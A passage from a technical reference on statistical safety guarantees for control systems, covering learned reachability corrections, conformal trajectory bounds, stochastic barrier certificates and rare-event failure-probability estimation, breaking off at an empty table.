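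A single threshold, like a single inflation for a surrogate, shrinks the safe set everywhere to account for errors in one region. In a car example with a deliberately undertrained network, the failures clustered around one heading, but the correction also expanded the unsafe set at headings where the network was accurate. Sorting the states into ten groups by predicted error and correcting each group separately recovered 35% more safe volume.

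The procedure is also sensitive to outliers, since a single failing start with a high learned value can determine δ. The 2023 version by Lin and Bansal allows some failures and computes ε from the number of failures, using the binomial formula that the conformal and scenario arguments share. On the nine-variable problem, a test with no failures certified 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. Allowing some failures raised the certified share to 81% and lowered the safety level to 99.974%. With β at 10^-16, choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes no practical difference.

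They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving errors on the unsafe side a thousand times the weight of errors on the safe side. The table shows how much of the state space they could certify at ε = 10^-4 and β = 10^-16.

| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

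Without retraining, no threshold for the last problem met the target, so the correction discarded the entire learned set.

### The missing opponent

Neither version simulates disturbances. Both papers model the plant as dx/dt = f(x, u) and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The three cars all cooperate, whereas one of the three vehicles in the original DeepReach problem was a pursuer. The certificate therefore means that the learned policy succeeds from nearly all certified starts when there are no disturbances and no adversary. The test does not cover the worst case in the definition of V.

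In the toy variant, every start between −1 and 1 passes a simulation without disturbances, because the controller pushes the state towards zero. An opponent who chooses the disturbances can force a failure from the 30% of those starts that lie at or beyond ±0.7. Simulating random disturbances doesn't help much in finding these failures. From x = 0.75, the opponent can force a failure in three steps, but uniform random disturbances cause one in only about 12 runs per million.

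An analyst could instead simulate the disturbance that the learned function rates as worst. This is a harder test, but a pass covers only that disturbance, which may be far from the worst case exactly where the network is wrong. The choice of disturbance makes a large difference in practice. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports two-aircraft runs that started from states known to be safe and used DeepReach's policy to override the normal controller when needed. In the six-variable version, 3.4% of runs ended in a collision when the pursuer always turned towards the other aircraft, and 9.8% when it followed a learned worst-case strategy.

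### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods keep the simulation test and improve its inputs. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, to help train the network, and then applies the same threshold correction. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate when the learned safety policy takes over from the normal controller. The resulting guarantee covers the combined controller that the system would run.

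Checking the equation itself brings the opponent back, because H already contains the worst disturbance. Suppose the learned value V̂ never exceeds l, and

∂V̂/∂t + H(x, ∇V̂) ≥ −δ

at every state and time. Under the learned policy, V̂ can then fall by at most δ per unit of time, whatever the disturbance does. A run that starts with V̂ above δT keeps V̂ above zero, and since l is at least V̂, it never enters the unsafe set. Raising the threshold to δT therefore gives a set that is safe against every disturbance.

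The difficulty is proving the inequality everywhere. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, bound the residual over the whole domain with an SMT solver, an automated prover for logical and arithmetic constraints, and retrain the network on any counterexamples the solver finds. The result is sound, but the search becomes harder as the network and the number of variables grow.

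Givens and colleagues instead estimate δ by sampling, and they change the training so that less correction is needed. Their network's structure guarantees that V̂ ≤ l, and the loss pushes the residual past zero to the safe side by a small margin. A second loss term stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe. After training, they draw 200,000 random pairs of state and time and set δ to one of the largest violations, which bounds the violation for 99% of such pairs with 99.9% confidence.

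| Problem | State variables | Opponent | Pairs violating the conditions, DeepReach / ConDR | Unsafe share after correction, DeepReach / ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | yes | 25% / 1% | 11.6% / 9.7% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | yes | 52% / 3% | 12.9% / 9.4% |
| Three cars | 9 | no | 49% / 3% | 37.9% / 24.7% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | no | 49% / 3% | 12.4% / 7.1% |

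The true share of unsafe states is 8.6% and 7.4% in the two aircraft problems and unknown in the others. Part of ConDR's advantage is that its threshold has to move only half as far as DeepReach's for the same δ, because DeepReach's values can exceed l. When Givens and colleagues used the true answer to set each method's threshold so that it missed at most 1% of unsafe states, the two unsafe sets in the six-variable problem were almost the same size, at 7.60% for DeepReach and 7.63% for ConDR. ConDR's practical advantage is that it gets close to this result without knowing the true answer.

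The sampled δ does not prove safety, as Givens and colleagues acknowledge. The safety argument requires the inequality to hold at every point along a run, but the sample supports it for only 99% of points. If V̂ drops steeply in a narrow region that most runs cross, such as the gap between two obstacles, that region can contain less than 1% of the points and still undermine the safety claim for most starting states. A simulation test would complement the sampled check by catching such failures for the opponents it includes.

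Jang and Xiao also train from the safe side, but for a robot whose obstacles change. Their network takes only nearby obstacles as input and is trained to label as much volume safe as possible without violating the inequality. For a quadrotor with ten state variables in a large room, 0.025% of runs from states labelled safe ended in a collision, compared with 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. The states their network labelled safe covered 96% of a reference safe set there, but only 79% among dense obstacles, where the method has to merge neighbouring obstacles into larger ones. Jang and Xiao do not model disturbances or claim formal soundness.

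Of these corrections, CARe offers the strongest guarantee on problems its solver can finish. ConDR has the best evidence so far on larger problems, although its tests against an opponent cover at most six variables.

### Classifiers that decline to answer

A simpler option is to learn only the sign. In neural state classification, introduced by Phan and colleagues in 2018, a conventional verification tool labels sampled states according to whether an unsafe state is reachable within a time limit, and a network learns to predict the label. The labels account for the worst case over every choice that the model leaves open, including disturbances if the model contains them, so only the claim about the network's errors is statistical. However, the method works only for systems that the tool can analyse.

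The classifiers reached 99.25% to 99.98% accuracy on six systems but did not indicate which answers to distrust. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, add a rule for rejecting uncertain ones. The score of a label is one minus the probability the network assigns it. For a new state, the rule compares the scores of "safe" and "unsafe" with the scores of the correct labels on 6,000 calibration states, and keeps each label whose score is not unusually high. It accepts the prediction only if exactly one label remains. If both remain, the state is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is unlike the calibration data.

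| System | Inputs to the classifier | States rejected | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 2 | 4.78% | 31 of 31 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.84% | 7 of 7 |
| Cruise controller | 4 | 0.55% | 5 of 6 |

Each test used 10,000 states, and each decision took about 3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use during operation. A monitor could pass rejected states to a slower verification tool or a conservative fallback controller.

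Bortolussi and colleagues chose the rejection level after plotting the test states, though without looking at their labels, so the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results. The level was about 1 in 6,000, the lowest possible with 6,000 calibration states, so the worst calibration error largely determines what the rule rejects.

The guarantee also averages over safe and unsafe states. If only 1% of states are unsafe, an overall error rate of 1 in 6,000 would allow the classifier to miss 1.7% of the unsafe states. Calibrating on unsafe states alone would bound the share missed, but a bound of 1 in 6,000 would take about 6,000 labelled unsafe states.

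## Covering the whole run rather than each time step

The failure rate over a whole run can also be much higher than the failure rate at each time step. Suppose an analyst computes 100 sets, one for each time step, and each set contains the state at that step in 99% of runs. The share of runs that stay inside the sets at every step could be anything from 0% to 99%.

If the set for each of 100 time steps contains 99% of runs, the share of runs that stay inside throughout depends on how escapes at different steps are related. If the same 1% of runs are outside at every step, the share is 99%. If the escapes are independent, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If every run leaves exactly once, for example because a single gust hits each flight at a random step, it is 0%. An analyst who doesn't know how the escapes are related has to rely on the union bound, under which the probability of at least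 one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the guarantee for the whole run is 0%.

A height ceiling requires coverage of the whole run, because exceeding it at any step is a failure. Coverage at a single step is enough only when the requirement applies at a single time, such as touchdown. The diffusion-model sets described earlier miss at most 0.1% of states at each step, so over 50 steps the union bound guarantees that at least 95% of runs stay inside the sets throughout.

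### Dividing the failure probability among components

One remedy is to make each separate bound strict enough for the union bound to give a useful total. A run of K steps with n state variables has nK components. Let R_j be the surrogate's error in component j and q_j the calibrated bound on it. If each bound fails with probability at most ε/(nK), then

P( R_j > q_j for some j ) ≤ Σ_j P( R_j > q_j ) ≤ nK · ε/(nK) = ε.

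The proof needs no assumption about how the errors are related, but the strict level for each component takes many runs. The conformal rank rule gives a finite bound only if

N ≥ nK/ε − 1.

Hashemi and colleagues used this remedy in 2023 but stated a minimum about twice as large, (1+δ)/(1−δ) with δ = 1 − ε/(nK). The table compares both minimums with the number of runs they used for their three benchmarks at 99% coverage.

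| Benchmark | Components nK | Runs used | Rank rule needs | Their formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 300 | 40,000 | 29,999 | 59,999 |
| Quadcopter | 600 | 40,000 | 59,999 | 119,999 |
| Laub–Loomis (seven state variables) | 1,400 | 160,000 | 139,999 | 279,999 |

All three fall short of the stated formula, but only the quadcopter falls short of the rank rule. The preprint and the published conference paper both give 40,000 runs for it. At 99%, the rule requires the 40,001st smallest of 40,000 errors, which does not exist. Hashemi and colleagues also plotted 100,000 further runs against the quadcopter flowpipe. If they had counted the runs that left it at any step and found at most about 920, this holdout test would have established 99% coverage with 99% confidence.

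The 24 million runs quoted at the start of this reference come from applying the same formula in the 2024 comparison, at 99.99% coverage with nK = 1,200. The rank rule needs 12 million runs, which would take about 23 hours to simulate at the speed reported in 2023 (273 seconds for 40,000 runs). Adding a 95% confidence level, with the remaining 5% divided equally among the components, raises the number to about 121 million.

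### One score for the whole run

The other remedy combines the errors before calibrating. Each run gets a single score, the largest of its weighted errors:

R = max( α_1 R_1, α_2 R_2, …, α_nK R_nK ).

If q is the calibrated threshold, R ≤ q holds exactly when R_j ≤ q/α_j for every j. This single event covers all components at all steps, so there are no separate failure probabilities to add up. The rank rule at 99.99% then needs only 9,999 runs, regardless of nK. Simulating them takes about 70 seconds at the same speed.

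The threshold depends on the number of error components, because the largest of many errors tends to exceed the largest of a few. For independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the 99% bound is 2.58 for one component, 3.89 for 100 and 4.45 for 1,200. The union bound gives almost the same widths in this case, but its intervals become much too wide when errors occur together, as when a vehicle turns unexpectedly and the prediction is wrong at every later step.

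Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, compared a single score for the whole run with a union bound over time steps, using two predictors and a 95% target. One predicted the positions of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, and the other the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25. With the single score, average whole-run coverage was 95.6% for the pedestrians and 95.3% for the aircraft. With the union bound it was 99.5% and 99.3%, and the regions were larger. The single score shrank the pedestrian regions more than the aircraft regions, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors. The small sample also matters, because dividing the allowed 5% miss rate among 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each, and with 646 calibration runs the rank rule then picks the largest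 error at every step. A few outliers therefore set the size of all the union-bound regions.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose a surrogate is usually wrong by 0.1 at the first step and by 1 at the last. With equal weights, the late errors determine nearly every score, and the bound at the first step is ten times wider than necessary. Weights of 10 on the first step and 1 on the last would correct this. The guarantee holds for any positive weights, provided the analyst chooses them without using the calibration runs.

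Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights using runs set aside for this purpose, 50 in the pedestrian case. The weights minimise the required quantile of those runs' scores and must add up to 1, which rules out all-zero weights. To make the problem tractable, they replace each maximum with the inequalities R ≥ α_t R_t, one for each step t, and write the quantile as the solution of a linear program, whose optimality conditions become constraints. Some of these conditions require at least one of two nonnegative variables to be zero, which makes the whole problem a linear complementarity program. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the inequalities leave the optimal value unchanged. Using them also removes the yes-or-no variables, which cut the average solving time for the pedestrians from 0.53 to 0.21 seconds.

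This choice of objective has a side effect. Let r_t = q/α_t be the bound at step t. Because the weights add up to 1,

q = 1 / (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_T),

where T is the number of steps. Minimising q therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the bounds, and the smallest bounds have the most influence on it. For two steps, the objective prefers bounds of 0.05 and 2 to bounds of 0.1 and 1. The quantile training described earlier minimises the sum of the bounds instead and prefers the second pair. If a requirement is most likely to fail late in the run, the sum is the better objective.

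After training, Hashemi and colleagues use another 2,000 quadcopter runs to tighten their weights. For each component, they find the largest ratio of its error in a run to that run's score, and set 1/α_j to that ratio. This is the smallest value that doesn't raise any of these runs' scores. The step shrinks the needlessly wide bound on any component that never came close to determining a score. The calculation has a closed-form solution and took 29 seconds. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* uses standard-deviation scaling, which needs no optimisation.

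### Why whole runs count as independent draws

The conformal argument requires the new score to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Whole runs meet this requirement because the simulator draws a new starting state and new noise for each one. Individual states within a run do not, because each depends on the one before it and later states usually have a different distribution from earlier ones. Treating a run as a single random vector with n(K+1) entries gives it a single random score, so the argument holds however strongly the entries depend on one another. Hashemi and colleagues note that this works even when the next state depends on the system's earlier history as well as its current state.

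So 20,000 runs of 100 steps contain 2 million states but count as only 20,000 draws. Cutting a recording into pieces does not create more draws. If an analyst divides one 38-minute flight into 459 five-second pieces, they all share the same vehicle, battery and weather, so 459 pieces without an escape do not support the 99% claim that 459 independent runs would. Separate flights on the same windy morning have the same problem to a lesser degree.

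### Chaining five-second guarantees

The quadcopter runs last five seconds, and an hour contains 720 such segments. If each segment has 99.99% coverage, the union bound gives at least 92.8% coverage for the hour (1 − 720 × 0.0001). If the segments were independent, this would rise only to 93.1%. The union bound falls to zero after about 14 hours.

All 720 segments also use the same flowpipe, so an unlucky calibration set affects every one of them. With 20,000 calibration runs, one calibration set in twenty gives a guarantee below 83% for the hour.

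To reach 99.99% for the whole hour by this route, the rank rule requires 7.2 million five-second runs, or 10,000 hours of simulated flight. Calibrating directly on hour-long runs requires 9,999 of them, so chaining saves no simulation time. Its advantage is that the surrogate has to predict only five seconds, but every segment must start from the distribution used in calibration, which is a condition that hour-long runs do not need.

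The quadcopter fails this condition at the start of the second segment. In calibration, all angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. Five seconds later, noise has acted on all of them, so the probability that they are all exactly zero is zero. The second segment therefore starts outside the calibrated starting set, and the 99.99% figure does not apply to it.

Overlapping starting distributions may not be enough either. The toy loop's sampled set misses far more runs from x = 1 than on average, so if earlier segments tended to end near x = 1, their coverage would be a poor guide to the next segment's. But if the new starting density is at most c times the calibrated one everywhere, the miss rate can rise by a factor of at most c. In the toy loop, the state settles into ±0.2 with a density of at most 5, while the calibrated density is 0.5, so c is 10, but no finite c exists for the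 quadcopter.

One fix is to calibrate on starting states drawn from the loop's long-run distribution, which is the same for every segment. The union bound then holds for as long as the loop stays in that distribution, but the analyst has to cover take-off separately.

A second fix is to calibrate only a component of the run that does not depend on the starting state. If a linear surrogate is exact, its error comes entirely from the noise, so the same error box applies to every segment. Each later segment's predictions must then start from the whole inflated set at the end of the previous segment. In the toy loop with three-step segments, the 99% noise bound is ±0.144, and the end sets shrink from ±0.269 to ±0.178 and settle at ±0.165. In a loop whose runs spread apart, the end sets would grow with each segment. A real surrogate also has model error, which depends on the starting state. In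 the experiments of *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, sets built this way kept average coverage above 99% when the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

### Stochastic barrier certificates

A third approach drops the flowpipe and looks for a function B that measures how close each state is to failure. The function must satisfy four conditions:

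- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(x) ≤ γ at every starting state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- E[ B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x ] ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state x, where E is the average over the disturbance and c ≥ 0.

Then

P( the run enters the unsafe set within K steps ) ≤ γ + cK.

To see why, take c = 0 and think of B as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with at most γ, and no bet has a positive expected gain. If the chance of ever reaching 1 were above γ, a gambler who stopped on reaching 1 would end with more than γ on average, which is impossible with such bets. For c > 0, the same argument applies to B(x(k)) + c(K − k), which starts at no more than γ + cK and never rises on average.

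A process that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses this concept to define barrier certificates. When c = 0, the bound holds indefinitely. The method also doesn't need to chain results from one time step to the next, because the fourth condition applies at every safe state, regardless of the distribution that brought the loop there.

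In the toy loop, disturbances are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, starting states lie within ±0.2, and states at or beyond ±0.6 are unsafe. A simple choice is B = x²/0.36. The average of x(k+1)² is 0.25x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01/0.36 = 0.028, and the starting range gives γ = 0.11. A steeper function, B = exp(30x² − 10.8), gives c = 0.000012 and γ = 0.000068. Because the loop is linear, the exact chance of being unsafe at each step can also be computed, and adding these chances gives a third bound.

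| Steps | Quadratic B | Exponential B | Sum of exact chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.019% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | no bound | 0.13% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | no bound | 12% | 0.2% |

So the choice of B can decide whether the certificate is useful. Even the better function here gives a bound about 60 times too high after 100 steps. The exact probability of failure satisfies the conditions with c = 0, and every other valid B with c = 0 lies on or above it. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* approaches the search for B through dynamic programming, which computes such probabilities backwards in time. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops barrier conditions for finite horizons.

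No choice of B can give this loop a useful guarantee for unlimited time, because Gaussian noise of constant size will eventually push the state past ±0.6 with probability 1. Such a guarantee requires noise that is bounded or fades as the state approaches its target. In one loop with fading noise, each step halves the state with probability 0.9 and doubles it with probability 0.1, and states at or beyond ±1 are unsafe. The function B = |x| satisfies the conditions with c = 0, so a start within ±1/16 leads to failure with probability at most 1/16. A better choice is B = |x|^p with 2^p = 9, whose average after one step is (0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9)B = B. This lowers the bound to 9^−4, or 1 in 6,561, which is the exact probability of failure from a start at 1/16.

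### Barrier certificates from data

Now suppose the analyst knows that the state halves or doubles but not how often. In 1,000 observed steps, it doubles 100 times. With 99% confidence, the probability of doubling is below 0.1242. Repeating the calculation with this value gives 2^p = 7.05 and a failure bound of about 1 in 2,500, again for unlimited time. All 1,000 steps can come from one run because the estimate uses only the choices between halving and doubling, which are independent even though the states depend on one another.

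Three recent papers concern guarantees of this kind, with both a probability and a confidence level, for systems whose behaviour or noise the analyst knows only from data. They cover different lengths of time: *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) and *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026).

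Estimation errors matter more over long horizons because an error in c is added at every step. In the Gaussian toy loop, an error of 0.00001 adds 0.1% over 100 steps. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that B can be capped at 1, requires 23 billion sampled disturbances to estimate the average of B that accurately at one state with 99% confidence. An inequality that also uses the small variance of B near x = 0 requires about 300,000. A direct holdout test of a 0.1% failure rate over 100 steps takes 4,603 runs, or about 460,000 simulated steps, and covers the whole starting distribution. Over a short horizon, direct testing is usually simpler.

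The fourth condition must also hold at every safe state, not just those in the sample. Earlier data-driven work, including papers that *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* cites, applies scenario optimisation and its wait-and-judge variant to barrier certificates. The approach suits a polynomial B, because the conditions are linear in its coefficients. But a scenario theorem alone, like ConDR's sampled check, still allows the condition to fail on a fraction ε of the sampled distribution. To rule out these failures, the analyst can require the condition to hold with a margin at each sampled state and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. But for the quadcopter, even a grid with ten points per coordinate would have 10^12 states.

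## Showing that a failure is very rare

A system that operates for years needs a tiny failure probability in each short run, because the risks of successive runs add up. Under the zero-violation rule, an analyst needs 4.6 billion runs without a failure to claim ε = 10^-9, a figure familiar from aviation, with 99% confidence. At 10 milliseconds a run, that takes 533 days on one processor core or 13 hours on a thousand, so the test remains an option with a fast simulator. With a detailed simulator that needs a minute per run, it would take nearly 9,000 core-years.

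Rare-event methods make failures artificially common, then correct the estimated failure probability to account for this. A failure can mean entering an unsafe region or leaving a computed flowpipe.

### Bounding a failure rate and estimating it

The 4.6 billion runs prove an upper bound on the failure probability p, but estimating p itself takes more runs. Crude sampling simulates N ordinary runs and counts the failures, which gives an estimate with relative variance (1−p)/(pN) (*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, 2026). A standard error of 10% of p therefore takes about 100/p runs. For p = 10^-9, that is 10^11 runs, or 32 years on one core.

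The bound takes 22 times less computation but is less informative, since a system that passes could have a failure probability of 10^-10 or 10^-15. The test also rejects many acceptable systems. A system whose failure probability is half the target passes only 10% of the time, and one whose failure probability is a tenth of the target passes 63% of the time.

### Weighting runs from another distribution

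Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal distribution q under which failures are common. It then weights each failure by how much more or less likely that run is under the nominal distribution p(τ), the one the claim is about:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(τ_i)·1[run τ_i fails], with w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ).

The weights make the estimate correct on average, provided that q can produce every failure that the nominal distribution can.

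Suppose a quadcopter hits its ceiling only when an upward gust exceeds six standard deviations. If the gust is Gaussian, the probability of failure is 9.9 × 10^-10. The analyst shifts the mean of the gust from 0 to 6 standard deviations, so that half the simulated runs fail, and weights each failure at gust x by e^(18−6x). About 690 runs then give a 10% standard error, compared with 10^11 for crude sampling.

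A real run has a disturbance at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that the plant and controller terms cancel in the importance weight, leaving a product over time steps of each disturbance's nominal density divided by its proposal density. The analyst therefore needs to know the distribution of the disturbances but not the equations of the loop.

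A product of many likelihood ratios can vary enormously. If the proposal shifts 100 Gaussian disturbances by half a standard deviation each, in a direction that has no effect on failure, the mean square of the estimator grows by a factor of e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. A proposal for a long run therefore has to shift the disturbances only in directions that affect failure.

### Fitting the proposal by cross-entropy

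The ideal proposal is the distribution of runs given that they fail. Every weight would then equal p and a single run would give the exact answer, but computing the weight requires knowing p. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match within a family of distributions q_θ, by choosing θ to minimise the average of −log q_θ(τ) over failing runs. Failing runs are what the analyst lacks at the start, so the method approaches them gradually:

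1. Draw runs from the current proposal, beginning with the nominal distribution.
2. Keep the tenth of them that came closest to failure.
3. Refit θ to those runs, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until a tenth of the runs fail, then fit θ to the failures.
5. Draw fresh runs from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

In the ceiling example, with a Gaussian proposal of fixed width, the method would converge to a mean of 6.16, the average of the gusts that cause a failure.

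### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the disturbances alone and restarts promising runs instead. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out the version with fixed levels:

1. Choose a score that rises as a run approaches failure, and a series of thresholds, the last of which is failure itself.
2. Simulate n runs, and save the complete simulator state whenever a run first crosses the first threshold.
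3. Start n new runs from the saved states with fresh noise, and record the fraction that reach the next threshold.
4. Repeat for each level, and multiply the fractions.

In an ideal case, a run reaches a failure of probability 10^-9 by passing nine levels, each with probability 0.1. With n partial runs per level, the estimated fraction that pass a level has relative variance 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n, and the nine variances add up to about 81/n. Setting this sum to 0.01 gives n = 8,100, or 72,900 partial runs in all. Crude sampling needs 10^11 runs for the same accuracy.

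This ideal case assumes that the analyst has placed the thresholds so that every probability is 0.1, and that all 8,100 runs at a level start from independent draws from the true distribution of states in which runs cross that threshold. In practice, the 8,100 runs start from about 810 saved states, so roughly ten runs share each state. If some of those states are much closer to failure than others, the estimate varies more than the formula predicts.

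Adaptive versions address the first assumption by setting each threshold from the runs themselves. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the usual rule of putting the next threshold where about a tenth of the current runs exceed it. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, prove that for large samples, adaptive thresholds give estimates as precise as the best fixed thresholds do. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is right on average, but they assume exact resampling, which is the second assumption.

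The score also has to be quick to compute. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) tested automatically derived scores on an event with probability 5 × 10^-7. Crude sampling had taken 318 million runs and 30 hours to establish that probability. Beyond a certain level of detail, the scores slowed the simulation so much that the estimates got worse.

Splitting also needs randomness during the run, because if only the starting state is random, a restarted run repeats the original exactly. A variant called subset simulation instead makes small random changes to the starting state and keeps the new states whose runs still pass the threshold, but the resulting samples are correlated.

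### Missed failure modes

If the quadcopter in the example also hits the ground when a downward gust exceeds five standard deviations, the total failure probability rises to 2.9 × 10^-7. An analyst who knows only about the ceiling still shifts the gust distribution upwards by six standard deviations. With 10,000 runs, the estimate comes out near 10^-9 with an apparent standard error of 2.6%, although the true value is 290 times as large. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because about one draw in 5 × 10^27 would be a ground strike with a weight of around 10^21, but no practical sample will contain such a draw.

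*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this example and shows the same effect in a two-dimensional experiment with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one region, and its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, although their apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The score used in splitting can cause such underestimates, for instance if it measures only the distance to the ceiling, so that every run that sinks is discarded.

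More runs from the same proposal seldom reveal the problem, and neither does the sample variance. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), a test that waits for the estimated variance to become small will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the proposal fits. Choi and Glynn (2025) find in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that, in the meantime, such an estimate converges to the probability of a smaller event inside the failure event, roughly the part that the proposal has reached so far.

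The number of runs required grows like e^D, where D is the relative entropy between the distribution of failing runs and the proposal, a measure of how badly the proposal fits that distribution. For the ceiling alone, e^D is about 6, but with the ground included it is about 6 × 10^27. Computing D requires knowing how the loop fails, so D is more useful for explaining a bad estimate than for detecting one.

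### Certifying efficiency

Arief and colleagues say that an estimator has an efficiency certificate if the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a polynomial in ln(1/p). When p falls from 10^-6 to 10^-9, ln(1/p) grows by a factor of 1.5, while the crude Monte Carlo sample size grows by a factor of 1,000. With Gaussian disturbances, an estimator can meet this condition if its proposal covers every dominating point. A dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of the failure region. In the gust example these points are 6 and −5, and an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on them gives a 10% standard error from about 1,200 runs.

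The dominating points of a black-box system are unknown, so Arief and colleagues settle for an estimate that reliably does not understate the failure probability. They train a neural classifier on sampled disturbances, then enlarge its "failure" region until it contains every true failure. An optimiser finds all the dominating points of the enlarged region, and importance sampling estimates that region's probability.

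The enlargement works only if failures are orthogonally monotone, meaning that a failing run would still fail if every disturbance were more extreme. A neural controller can easily violate this condition. For example, it might cope with a strong gust that resembles its training data but fail in a weaker, unfamiliar one. Their main test used a conventional rule-based driver, and even that system seems to be only close to monotone. The driver followed a car that made 15 random accelerations over 60 seconds. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, could check whether the crash rate was below 10^-8, compared with 3.7 months for crude sampling.

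### Bounds for a finite number of runs

An efficiency certificate describes how the cost grows, and it does not give an upper limit on p from a particular set of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a limit. Their proposal is a defensive mixture, which draws from a distribution aimed at failures with probability α and from the nominal distribution otherwise. No weight can then exceed 1/(1−α). With confidence 1−β,

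p ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V̂ ln(2/β)/N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / ( 3(N−1)(1−α) ),

where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. A good proposal shrinks the second term. A bad one makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

The third term doesn't depend on the quality of the proposal. At 99% confidence and α = 0.15, it is about 14.5/N. Certifying a failure probability of 10^-9 would therefore take at least 14.5 billion runs, about three times as many as the zero-violation rule requires. The method is useful instead for tightly bounding larger failure probabilities. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a twelve-state quadrotor under a conventional controller. The true failure probability was about 0.0137, and a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the holdout formula.

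I doubt that a better inequality could remove this limit. If we divide all possible runs into a billion regions, each with nominal probability 10^-9, any fixed proposal has to give at least one region a probability of 10^-9 or less. If the failures fill that region, 4.6 billion draws have about a 1% chance of missing it. A method can need far fewer runs only if it assumes something about where failures lie, such as monotonicity or a score that predicts them.

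Adaptive methods bring back the problem of repeating a test until it passes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that stopping once the estimate settles invalidates any confidence interval meant for a fixed sample size. The analyst can instead use a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, or fit the proposal distribution first and then draw a fixed number of fresh runs.

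Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that bounding the probability of an event can take far fewer trials if the event requires passing a series of stages. They study AI agents that must pass milestones, but the mathematics applies to any chain of stages. The tester starts separate trials at each stage and checks that none passes it. If a system must pass nine stages in one unbroken sequence, five unsuccessful trials per stage, or 45 in total, are enough to show with 99% confidence that the probability of passing all nine is at most 10^-9.

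The assumption is that at every stage, and after every possible history, the chance of passing to the next stage is no higher in operation than in the trials. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 has a damaged rotor that carries it through all nine stages towards a crash. If each trial used a fresh vehicle, the estimated chance of passing each stage would be 0.001, and multiplying these estimates would give 10^-27 for the whole chain. The true probability is at least 0.001. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the trials do not test this assumption. A splitting simulation avoids this error if the saved states include the condition of the rotor.

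### Experiments on vehicles and robots

Early experiments showed that rare-event methods could work on learned controllers. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), for instance, compared two learned navigation policies. A 2024 method by Delecki and colleagues addresses missed failure modes by making the proposal distribution depend on the current state, with neural networks choosing the mean and covariance of each disturbance. For an inverted pendulum, which can fall either way, the trained proposal pushed it in whichever direction it was already leaning.

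The table compares the method with cross-entropy on four systems, in ten trials of 50,000 runs each. It gives each method's mean error and its standard deviation over the trials. The last column gives the number of crude runs needed to match the spread of the state-dependent method.

| System | Failure probability | Cross-entropy error | State-dependent error | Equivalent crude runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
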